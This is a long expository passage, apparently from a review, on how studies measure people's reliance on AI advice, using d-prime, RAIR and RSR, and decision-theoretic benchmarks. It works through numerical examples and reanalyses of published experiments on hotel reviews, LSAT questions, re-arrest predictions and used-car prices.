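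The results also depend on which advice is scored as wrong. In the news-headline dataset, ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines, and Berger and colleagues scored those answers as wrong, as the original study had. But ChatGPT made no false recommendation in those cases, so readers who ignored its answers were not resisting one. In the colonoscopy datasets, doctors gave their unaided and aided diagnoses at least two weeks apart, so some who seemed to accept the advice may simply have changed their minds.

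### Discrimination depends on the advice as well

An AI's confidence can help people spot its mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) use signal detection theory to study how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They call this metacognitive sensitivity and measure it as the difference between the AI's average confidence when it is right and its average confidence when it is wrong, in standard deviations.

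Under their model, a less accurate AI can be more helpful. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every case and uses the AI's confidence optimally. They reach about 80% with an AI that is 80% accurate but has a sensitivity of only 0.3, and about 84% with one that is 75% accurate and has a sensitivity of 1.5. The second AI's confidence lets them tell when to keep their own answer.

In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, 110 people watched moving dots and judged which colour was most common. They made better decisions when the AI's confidence scores were more informative. A low d′ in an experiment that shows only the AI's verdict may therefore reflect the presentation format as much as the participants' ability to tell good advice from bad.

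### How accuracy can rise without better discrimination

Berger and colleagues' model also shows what happens to people with no discrimination at all. If such a person accepts the same share of right and wrong advice, then for questions with two options:

Accuracy with advice = own accuracy + share accepted × (AI's accuracy − own accuracy)

In the hotel-review dataset, people were 51% accurate and the AI was 87% accurate. Accepting 30% of contradicting advice at random would raise people's accuracy to 62%, and accepting 80% would raise it to 80%. A format that increased acceptance from 30% to 80% would therefore improve accuracy by 18 points without helping anyone recognise a mistake. With the book reviews, where people were more accurate than the AI, the same increase would lower accuracy by 2 points.

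Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse the same problem for concurrent designs. They show that the agreement rate limits how accurate people can be. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases and a person follows it on 7. If those are the 7 right recommendations, the person gets all 10 cases right. If the person follows all 3 wrong recommendations and 4 of the right ones, they get only 4 right. In general:

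Highest possible accuracy = 100% − the gap between the agreement rate and the AI's accuracy

Lowest possible accuracy = the gap between 100% and the sum of the agreement rate and the AI's accuracy

Between these limits is the accuracy expected of someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often:

Accuracy without discrimination = agreement rate × AI's accuracy + (1 − agreement rate) × (1 − AI's accuracy)

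For an AI that is 70% accurate, these formulas give:

| Agreement rate | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy without discrimination | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 42% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of two explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first lowers the share of AI recommendations people follow from 50% to 30%, and all the recommendations they still follow are correct. The second raises that share to 90%, but all the recommendations people still reject are also correct. If an experiment measured only accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good, even though people who saw the second made the worst possible choices about what to reject.

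People can reach 100% accuracy only if their agreement rate equals the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues call anything above that rate over-reliance and anything below it under-reliance. But that rate isn't a good target for people who can't tell good advice from bad. In the table, they would get 58% right by following 70% of the advice and 70% right by following all of it. Rejecting too much advice also makes complementary performance impossible. If an AI is 90% accurate, people must follow more than 80% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it.

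People can also outscore the AI by luck. If a person follows 7 of 10 recommendations at random and 7 of the 10 are right, the chance of scoring more than 7 is 18%. If they follow 95 of 100 at random and 60 are right, the chance of scoring more than 60 is about 31%. Outscoring the AI on one short test is therefore weak evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad.

To compare studies, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure called the quality of reliance, which is 0 at the lowest possible accuracy and 1 at the highest. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who saw static explanations scored 0.29. In an experiment on explanations and fairness, people without explanations scored 0.53. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because by Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas, someone who can't tell right advice from wrong would score about 0.33 in the first experiment and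 0.43 in the second. The people in Liu's experiment did slightly worse than chance, following 85% of right advice and 87% of wrong advice. Those in the fairness experiment followed 67% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice.

Even the 67% and 50% figures may not show that people judged the advice well. Without people's answers from before they saw the advice, skill at the task can look like the ability to tell good advice from bad.

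### When the assumptions fail

RAIR and RSR remove coincidental agreement, but the d′ calculated from them can still be positive when people ignore the content of the AI's advice. They may just accept advice more often when they are unsure of their own answer. Suppose someone is unsure in half of the cases, and in those they are right 55% of the time and accept 60% of contradicting advice. In the other half they are sure, and they are right 90% of the time and accept 20% of contradicting advice. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, this gives a hit rate of 53%, a false alarm rate of 35% and a d′ of 0.45, which is about the average in Berger and colleagues' data. Knowing when to doubt oneself is useful, but it is different from recognising an AI's mistake. Researchers who collect confidence ratings with the first answers can check for this by calculating d′ separately at each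 level of confidence.

The formula for d′ also assumes that right and wrong advice vary equally in how believable they seem. This kind of assumption often fails in perception experiments. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* points out that people's impressions tend to vary more when a target is present than when it is absent.

If right advice varied more in believability than wrong advice, d′ would change with the criterion. Suppose the believability of wrong advice has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that of right advice has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A person who accepts anything above 2 has a measured d′ of 1.33. If they lower their criterion to 0, it drops to 0.67, although they are no worse at judging advice. Researchers could wrongly conclude that a format that only made people more willing to accept advice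 had harmed their judgement.

A single hit rate and false alarm rate aren't enough to test the equal-variance assumption, since many combinations of averages and spreads fit the same two numbers. Researchers can test it by asking people how sure they are that the advice is right, which shows how the two rates change as the cut-off moves. Trippas and colleagues did this and found that the equal-variance model worked well for logical arguments, which is encouraging but does not establish that it works for AI advice.

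Pooling data across people can show discrimination that no individual has. Suppose two people each judge 100 cases with right advice and 100 with wrong advice. One is right half the time alone and accepts 90% of the advice that contradicts their answer, whether it is right or wrong. The other is right 90% of the time alone and accepts 10%. Together, when advice contradicts their answers, they accept it in 46 of 60 cases where it is right and 54 of 140 where it is wrong. The pooled d′ is 1.0 even though each person's is 0, because the less accurate person, who accepts nearly everything, makes most of the mistakes that right advice could correct.

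Averaging each person's rates before calculating d′ avoids this error but can make d′ too low. If two people both have a d′ of 2, but one has a criterion of 1 and the other of −1, their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. The values calculated above from Schemmer and colleagues' and Berger and colleagues' averages could be too low for this reason.

Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging would solve both problems if everyone had judged many cases. With few cases, rates of 0% and 100% are common, and z is infinite for both. *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech*, a study of hearing, uses a standard type of correction that moves such rates slightly away from 0% and 100%. With a correction of half a case, someone who accepts all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice gets a d′ of 1.93 with three cases of each kind and 3.29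 with ten.

Differences between cases cause similar problems. In the bird experiment, high-ability participants had higher RAIR and RSR on complex cases than on simple ones, so their d′ depended on the mix of simple and complex photographs. A few unusual cases can also distort the results. In the first study of *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, an analysis that averaged over video clips supported the hypotheses, but one that allowed for random differences between clips did not. Later studies with more clips supported them even under the stricter analysis.

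A mixed-effects (or hierarchical) model, like the one described earlier for RAIR, can also estimate d′. *Assessing cognitive dysfunction in Parkinson's disease* uses one because its online tests collect few trials from each person. For AI advice, a simple version would be:

z(chance of accepting) = willingness to accept wrong advice + d′ × (1 if the advice is right, 0 if wrong) + this person's tendency + this case's tendency

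Researchers can let both people's willingness to follow advice and d′, their ability to tell good advice from bad, differ between presentation formats. If a format raises only willingness, people follow more advice of every kind. If it raises d′, they are better at choosing which advice to follow.

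## How much reliance would be right?

RAIR, RSR and d′ all treat following wrong advice as a mistake, even though it may have been the sensible choice at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises the question of whether a patient was wrong to choose the world's best doctor just because the treatment failed. If not, researchers need a standard for good reliance that doesn't depend on luck.

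### Judging the outcome or the strategy

By the usual standard, people rely on AI appropriately when they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, and Raees and Papangelis still use this standard in their 2026 review. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which requires people to accept advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and to reject it otherwise.

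One of their examples is a pair of identical loan applications, one of which ends in default. Suppose there are 100 such applications, the AI recommends approving them all, and 90 of the borrowers repay. Nothing in the applications distinguishes the 10 who default, so the best strategy is to approve all 100. If over-reliance is judged by outcomes, someone who does this over-relies 10 times. If they reject 10 applications at random instead, they can expect to over-rely 9 times, but to make 82 right decisions instead of 90.

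Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, apply the same reasoning to decisions in general. To judge whether someone was right to take an umbrella, researchers should compare the choice with the best response to the forecast, not with the weather that followed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a similar example in which the payoff is −100 for having no umbrella in the rain, −50 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 40%, the day will probably stay dry, but taking the umbrella is still the better choice because its expected payoff is −50 × 0.6 = −30, compared with −100 × 0.4 = −40 for leaving it.

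How a person should rely on an AI depends on what they can know. If they know only its past accuracy, they can only decide whether to follow it always or never. Fok and Weld point out that details of the case can help a person decide when to follow it. A camera's automatic exposure usually works well, but experienced photographers override it in snow. The advice itself can also help. If an AI rarely gives false alarms, a person can accept its alarms and check only the cases it clears.

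Fok and Weld also give an example in which Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both see when it is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. Judged by outcomes, both rely on the AI almost perfectly. The example is a good reason to report accuracy as well as reliance, but it doesn't favour judging reliance by strategy rather than by outcome, because both also follow the best strategy available.

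Ibrahim and colleagues used another standard when they searched a public database of AI incidents for overreliance. They counted cases in which people had relied on an AI without adequately checking or supervising it. This standard depends on how careful people were, so someone who checked the advice properly but still followed a wrong answer would not count as overreliant.

### The benchmarks

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman make the idea of a good strategy measurable in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the person's first answer and the AI's advice as two recommendations, and the final answer as a choice between them. They define the reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. In a sequential design, this is the switch fraction.

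The researchers then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker at three levels of performance:

- The rational baseline is the score from always following the AI or always keeping the first answer, whichever is better.
- The rational benchmark is the score of someone who sees the case, both recommendations and any explanation, knows how often each side is right in cases like this one, and chooses the recommendation with the higher expected score. The share of disagreements in which this ideal decision-maker follows the AI is the appropriate reliance level.
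- The mis-reliant rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.

In this framework, over-reliance means following the AI more often than is appropriate, and under-reliance means following it less often than is appropriate. Neither term refers to whether a particular piece of advice was right.

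The right amount of reliance depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. In a simulation, Berger and colleagues found that when the two are equally accurate, people do best if they lean neither towards accepting the AI's advice nor towards rejecting it. If the AI is more accurate, they should lean towards accepting its advice.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that choosing case by case can add. The researchers use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

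Reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (benchmark at the person's reliance level − person's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

### A worked example

In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the person and the AI disagree on 26, and the AI is right in 18 of these. They agree on the other 74 and are right in 72 of them. Suppose the screen shows the AI's confidence, which divides the disagreements into three groups.

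| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Person right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 13 | 1 | Follow the AI |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 2 | Follow the AI |
| Low | 6 | 1 | 5 | Keep the first answer |

Always following the AI gives the baseline of 90 right answers. The benchmark is 72 + 13 + 4 + 5 = 94. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 20 of the 26 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 77%.

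Now suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have the same first answers but use the advice differently.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 18) | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 8) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Reliance level | 54% | 77% | 88% |
| Right answers | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Benchmark at the same reliance level | 92 | 94 | 92 |
| Reliance loss | 2 answers (50%) | 0 | 2 answers (50%) |
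| Discrimination loss | 6 answers (150%) | 6 answers (150%) | 1 answer (25%) |

Ann follows the AI six fewer times than the ideal decision-maker and Cara follows it three more times, yet each loses two correct answers as a result. Ann's six missed switches are in the medium-confidence group, where the AI is only somewhat better. Cara's three extra switches are in the low-confidence group, where the AI is usually wrong. The researchers therefore measure reliance loss in score instead of comparing reliance levels directly.

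Ben follows the AI exactly as often as he should, but he gets fewer answers right than Cara, who over-relies. Following the same share of advice at random would have given him about 88 right answers on average, which is what he got. The framework doesn't include this comparison with chance, although it would help readers see that a discrimination loss of 150% can mean that someone is guessing.

People can have a small discrimination loss without having good judgement. Someone who always follows the AI has a discrimination loss of zero, because an ideal decision-maker forced to do the same would get the same 90 answers right. Their whole loss counts as reliance loss. A presentation format that made people follow the AI almost blindly could therefore reduce discrimination loss without teaching them anything. Unlike d′, which measures an ability, discrimination loss only measures how much performance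 is lost through poor choices at a given reliance level.

### Under-reliance and over-reliance at once

The framework also resolves a contradiction in how researchers use the usual terms. In several experiments, people with an AI did better than they would have alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But researchers found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance by the usual definition.

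Ben's results have the same pattern. His reliance level is exactly right, so telling him to trust the AI more or less would not address the problem. He seems to under-rely because his 88 right answers are fewer than the AI's 90, yet by outcomes he mostly over-relies. Of his 12 mistakes, 6 come from giving up a right answer for wrong advice, 4 come from rejecting right advice, and 2 are mistakes that he and the AI both made from the start.

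### Hotel reviews with a much better AI

The researchers applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker judged 20 reviews in one presentation format, with 80 workers per format. Workers earned 5 cents per review and 40% more for each correct answer.

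| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (AI alone) | 87.0% |

Lai and Tan measured trust as the agreement rate, the share of cases in which people's answers matched the AI's. It was 78.7% when people saw the real word highlighting and 73.4% when the highlighting was random. Together with the accuracy figure, the 78.7% implies that people who saw the real highlighting followed about 79% of right advice and 74% of wrong advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

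The reanalysis found that the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline of always following the AI. This is unsurprising, because people working alone were barely better than chance. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be right in about 86% of disagreements. Even someone who always knew which of the two was right would be correct in only about 94% of all cases, because both would be wrong in the rest. A real person, who has to work out from the text when to reject the advice, could gain much less.

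In every format, the baseline also exceeded the benchmark at the participants' own reliance level. Participants rejected so much advice that even perfect judgement about which advice to reject would not have matched the AI's accuracy. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether explanations produce complementary performance, though it could still show which formats made people more accurate.

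Highlighting and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance losses, but the accuracy statement led to lower discrimination loss. The researchers suggest that the statement helped people recognise when the AI was better than they were. This is hard to accept, because the statement was the same for every review and so gave no clue about which verdicts were wrong.

Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the AI was about 50% accurate. These participants followed it more often than people who were given no accuracy figure, and they got more answers right. Nothing they had been told justified the extra reliance, even though it led to better outcomes, because an adviser who is right half the time on a yes-or-no task is no better than a coin flip. When Lai and Tan added that the AI was correct 5 out of 10 times, participants followed it about as often as those given no figure.

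### LSAT questions with an equally good AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI alone would usually have done even better. They therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give each a better chance of correcting the other.

One of their tasks had 20 logical reasoning questions from LSAT preparation material, each with four possible answers. The AI got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. About 100 participants worked in each condition. Four groups saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. The first saw nothing more, the second also saw an explanation for the recommended answer, and the third saw explanations for the AI's top two answers. The fourth saw one explanation when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't. The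 researchers wrote the explanations with the help of the preparation book because no automated method produced good enough ones.

All four groups were more accurate than the AI alone or people alone, but none of the explanations significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence. Explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was right.

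The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. This lowered their scores only slightly, because the benchmark at their own reliance level was almost as high as the full benchmark. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss. They could have scored much higher by following the AI just as often but on different questions. A warning to trust the AI less would have addressed only a small part of their loss. The researchers recommend explanations that help people tell when the AI is likely to fail.

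Other experiments point to a different remedy, which is to encourage people to follow the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw a single overall recommendation. This rose to 66.9% with the most detailed display, because they followed the AI more.

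### Reliance without a first answer

The framework requires a first answer, but neither Lai and Tan nor Bansal and colleagues recorded one from people who received advice. The reanalysis therefore has to substitute answers from people who worked without AI. Coincidental agreement then becomes a problem again, because the person who gave the final answer may have agreed with the AI before seeing its advice.

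The effect can be large. Suppose everyone gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right alone, the AI gets 90% right, and all errors are unrelated. In the cases where a substitute's answer differs from the AI's, a participant who ignores the AI will still match it 62% of the time, so their reliance level will seem to be 62% when it is really zero. The effect is smaller if people tend to make the same mistakes. The total loss is less affected than its division into reliance loss and discrimination loss, because a participant's score can be calculated without knowing their first answer.

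### Probabilities and yes-or-no answers

The third reanalysis used the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted re-arrests, both as a probability and as a yes-or-no answer. People scored higher on the probabilities than on the yes-or-no answers. People who had the tool's help also gave better probability estimates than people working alone, but not better yes-or-no answers. This fits the original study's finding that participants did not convert probabilities into answers by a consistent rule.

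However, part of the difference in scores comes from the scoring. The researchers scored both probabilities and yes-or-no answers as 1 − (answer − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 for none. Suppose someone correctly believes that the chance of re-arrest is 60%. If they report 60%, their expected score is 0.76. If they have to answer yes or no, their best answer is yes, which has an expected score of only 0.60 even though their belief is the same. The comparison with people working alone is better evidence, because it compares answers of the same type.

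Fogliato and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the tool's estimate and people who saw it immediately. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore have brought their reliance closer to the right level without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the tool. But the other group gave no first answers, so this comparison also depends on substitutes for those answers.

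### Estimating what an ideal decision-maker would know

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how often the AI is right in cases like the one at hand. If every case is a different text, they can't learn this from repeated cases, so they estimate the benchmark in two ways. The upper estimate treats the experiment's data as a complete description of the possible cases, so the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the right answer to each one. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases and use each group's average results, checking on separate data that the groups aren't too narrow.

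In the 100-case example, the estimates might look like this:

| What the ideal decision-maker can tell apart | Benchmark | Appropriate reliance level |
|---|---|---|
| Every single case (upper estimate) | 98 | 69% |
| High, medium and low confidence (true value) | 94 | 77% |
| High confidence and everything else (lower estimate) | 92 | 54% |

One estimate of the benchmark is too high and the other is too low, but both give an appropriate reliance level that is too low. Ben appears to over-rely by both estimates, although his level is exactly right. By the lower estimate, Cara also appears to over-rely, and Ann's level appears perfect although she under-relies. Bounds on the benchmark score therefore don't bound the right amount of reliance.

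The upper estimate also largely returns to grading reliance by outcome rather than by strategy, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows every answer and so follows the AI only when it is right. The main results of the reanalyses use this estimate. The researchers repeated the analyses with grouped cases and reached the same conclusions, including that discrimination loss was the larger problem in the LSAT task.

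For the LSAT data, that check tests whether the results apply to new people, but not whether they apply to new questions. Everyone answered the same 20 questions, so a random split of the data leaves the same questions in both halves. An ideal decision-maker who learned the answers from one half would also do well on the other.

Logic questions pose a deeper difficulty because the right answer follows from the text, so a perfect reasoner would never be uncertain and would have no use for the AI. A large discrimination loss may then mean only that the questions are hard for people. The distinction between a bad strategy and bad luck is clearest for events such as re-arrests, which nobody could predict with certainty from the information on the screen.

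### When the right choice is neither answer

The ideal decision-maker can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Real people can also move to a third answer or correct a mistake that the AI shares, so they can score above the benchmark's supposed maximum.

This matters most for numerical answers. In the earlier example of estimates with independent errors, the mean squared error was 400 for the person and 100 for the AI. If nothing on the screen shows which number is closer to the truth, an ideal decision-maker who must choose one takes the AI's and has an error of 100. A real person who moves 80% of the way to the AI's number has an error of 80. The researchers acknowledge that their framework needs to be extended for such tasks. Their reanalysis of the re-arrest probabilities has the same limitation.

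Guo and colleagues removed the restriction in their 2025 paper. Their ideal decision-maker can give any answer, and they estimate what it would know by training a prediction algorithm on the available information. They cross-validate the algorithm by testing it on data it was not trained on. They then measure how much the best possible score rises when the AI's output is added to the information in people's own answers. A very accurate AI can still add little if people already have most of the information in its output.

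Researchers tested this idea with 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised their estimates with an AI's help. The researchers compared two AIs with almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. One of them also used two features disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, and it provided roughly twice as much information that people's own estimates lacked as the other AI did.

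People's average error fell by 6.24 percentage points with the more informative AI and by 5.96 points with the other, a small difference given how much more people could have gained from the first. The gap widened when the screen also highlighted the features through which the AI added information, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. Guo and colleagues built the extra information into the task, so the experiment shows that the measure can work but not how often real AIs differ in this way.

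In the same paper they reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available. The answers of people working alone contained about 15%, and those of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained about 30%. Seeing the predictions helped, but people did not use most of the information in them.

### Knowing what people were trying to achieve

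A benchmark also needs a payoff for every possible result. In the umbrella example, someone who minds getting wet and carrying an umbrella on a dry day equally should leave the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 40%. A researcher who assumed the original payoffs would wrongly call this a mistake. Hullman and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must tell participants how their decisions will be scored and give them enough information to work out the best response.

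Few experiments give participants enough information to work out how far to follow the AI. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions with AI advice, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 did so in at least one condition. Without an accuracy figure, for example, even a perfectly rational participant in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment could not have known how far to follow the AI.

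If researchers aren't sure of the payoffs, they can check whether their conclusion holds under different ones. Guo and colleagues do this when comparing AIs, by testing whether one offers at least as much useful information as another across a wide range of scoring rules. If it does, researchers can compare the two AIs without settling on the payoffs. If the order changes with the scoring rule, which AI helps people more depends on the payoffs.

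Even with the right payoffs, researchers cannot tell from the two losses why someone chose badly. Ibrahim and colleagues say reliance depends on how accurate people think the AI is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. A person who follows the AI in the wrong cases may have misjudged either the AI's accuracy or their own. These mistakes need different remedies, because information about the AI's errors will not help someone who has misjudged their own accuracy.

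### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model one specific way in which people misuse advice. They start from a similar division:

Benefit of AI advice = value of the AI's additional information − loss from using it badly

An ideal decision-maker has zero loss and can always ignore information, so information never harms them. Real people can be worse off with the information if the loss is larger than its value.

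Amin and colleagues attribute the loss to correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a positive test multiplies the odds of having it by four. A doctor who sees a positive result should put the chance at about 31%. If an AI has used only the same test, its advice adds no information. But a doctor who treats the advice as separate evidence will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 64%.

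In this example, the doctor and the AI initially agree. The framework of reliance loss and discrimination loss, like RAIR and RSR, covers only disagreements, so it would miss the mistake.

The harm from ignoring overlap between the AI's information and the person's depends on how large the overlap is. In Amin and colleagues' model, even a weak AI helps people if the overlap is low. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently good one helps. If it is high, it is best for either the person or the AI to decide alone, rather than for the AI to advise the person. If the AI keeps improving but people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best at any level of overlap. These mathematical results assume that people ignore the overlap completely, so people who learn to allow for it could benefit from advice where the model predicts harm.

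## Can the choice of metric change which presentation format wins?

Suppose researchers compare two presentation formats, A and B, on the same 100 yes-or-no cases, with an AI that is right on 70 of them. In both groups, people get 63 cases right before they see the AI's advice. Their first answers differ from the AI's in 25 cases where the AI is right and 18 where it is wrong. With format A, people switch to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases and 12 of the 18. With format B, they switch in 15 of the 25 and 4 of the 18.

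| Measure | Format A | Format B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 89% | 76% | A |
| Switch fraction | 74% | 44% | A |
| Right advice followed, all cases | 93% | 86% | A |
| RAIR | 80% | 60% | A |
| RSR | 33% | 78% | B |
| Wrong advice followed, all cases | 80% | 53% | B |
| Accuracy on initial disagreement | 60% | 67% | B |
| d′ | 0.41 | 1.02 | B |
| Accuracy | 71% | 74% | B |

A company that wants people to use its AI could truthfully report that format A raised RAIR by 20 points. A hospital worried about the AI's errors could truthfully report that format B more than doubled RSR. Accuracy favours B because A's five additional corrections come with eight additional mistakes:

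Format A: 63 + 20 − 12 = 71

Format B: 63 + 15 − 4 = 74

A format can do well on several of these measures without helping anyone. If it made people accept all advice, it would score 100% on the top four rows, yet people would get only 70 cases right. If it put the advice where nobody noticed it, RSR would be 100% and people would get 63 right. Sensitivity (d′) avoids both problems and favours B here, but a format with a higher d′ can still lead to fewer right answers.

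### The same two formats with a better AI

Suppose the AI now gets 90 of the 100 cases right, and people respond to right and wrong advice as before. On their own, they get 64 right. Their first answers contradict right advice in 35 cases and wrong advice in 9.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected (of 35) | 28 | 21 |
| Right answers given up (of 9) | 6 | 2 |
| Right final answers | 64 + 28 − 6 = 86 | 64 + 21 − 2 = 83 |

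Format A now wins on accuracy, although RAIR, RSR and d′ are unchanged for both formats. Judged by complementary performance, the two formats tie with each AI. With the 70% AI, people did better with either format than they or the AI did alone, ignoring statistical significance. With the 90% AI, neither format reaches the 90 right answers that the AI gets alone.

The accuracy ranking depends on how often the AI is right when it contradicts someone. If that share is q, then in every 100 disagreements people with format A correct 20 × q more mistakes than people with format B, and give up 44 × (1 − q) more right answers. The two are equal when q is 44 ÷ (20 + 44), or 69%. In general, when one format has a higher RAIR and a lower RSR than another:

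Tipping point = difference in RSR ÷ (difference in RAIR + difference in RSR)

Above the tipping point, the format with the higher RAIR gives more right answers. The AI was right in 58% of disagreements in the original example and 80% in the new one, so the tipping point lies between them. This assumes that people don't change their behaviour when the AI improves, though they might if they notice.

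The tipping point matters because researchers often oversample the AI's mistakes, as in the hotel-review experiment. Suppose they use 50 right and 50 wrong recommendations, and participants are right 63% of the time on their own, with errors unrelated to the AI's. Format B would then beat A by about 10 points, 67% to 57%. A hospital that chose B based on that result and used it with the AI that is right 90% of the time would get three fewer right answers per 100 cases than with A.

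The formats also need different improvements. With the 90% AI, someone who always knew whether to switch would get 99 cases right. People with format B switch only 23 times and get 83 right. If they had chosen those 23 cases perfectly, they would have got 87 right. They lose 12 answers by following the AI too rarely and 4 by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these two kinds of loss. People with format A lose only 1 answer by following too rarely, but 12 by following in the wrong cases. Encouraging people to accept more advice would therefore help with format B but make almost no difference with format A.

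### Used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which the format that won on accuracy lost on catching errors. The 240 participants had bought or assessed used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each looked at 16 listings from a German website, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts supplied the correct answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, was right on 12 of each participant's 16 listings.

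The researchers had asked the model about each car three times: once with only the photographs, once with only the specifications, and once with both. They showed the overall recommendation, which used both, to four groups of 60 people. The first group saw nothing else from the model. The second also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, the third also saw a short written explanation of the overall recommendation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each. The design was concurrent, so the researchers couldn't calculate a switch fraction, RAIR or RSR.

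| What participants saw | Agreement rate | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 65% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 70% | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 69% | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 74% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The fullest format wins on agreement, following right advice and accuracy, but the barest format wins on overriding wrong advice. The order of the two formats in between also depends on the metric, since separate verdicts produced slightly more agreement than an explanation did but slightly lower accuracy.

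The paper calls its accuracy measure "appropriate reliance", which is reasonable for a yes-or-no task, where people can be right only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice. Appropriate reliance rose by 5.1 points. Most of that rise can be explained by people agreeing with the AI more often, though a reader who sees only the 5.1-point figure might think they had become better at judging the advice. Agreement rose by 9.3 points, and if it had risen equally for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by 0.75 × 9.3 − 0.25 × 9.3, or about 4.6 points. Schoeffer and colleagues' formula for accuracy without discrimination gives the same figure.

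The researchers reach a similar conclusion from the rates themselves. For each percentage point increase in how often people followed right advice, the rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell by about 0.88 points. It would have fallen by 1 point if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Accuracy still rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. It would have dropped only if people had lost more than 3 points on wrong advice for each point they gained on right advice. With equal amounts of right and wrong advice, the same changes would have raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

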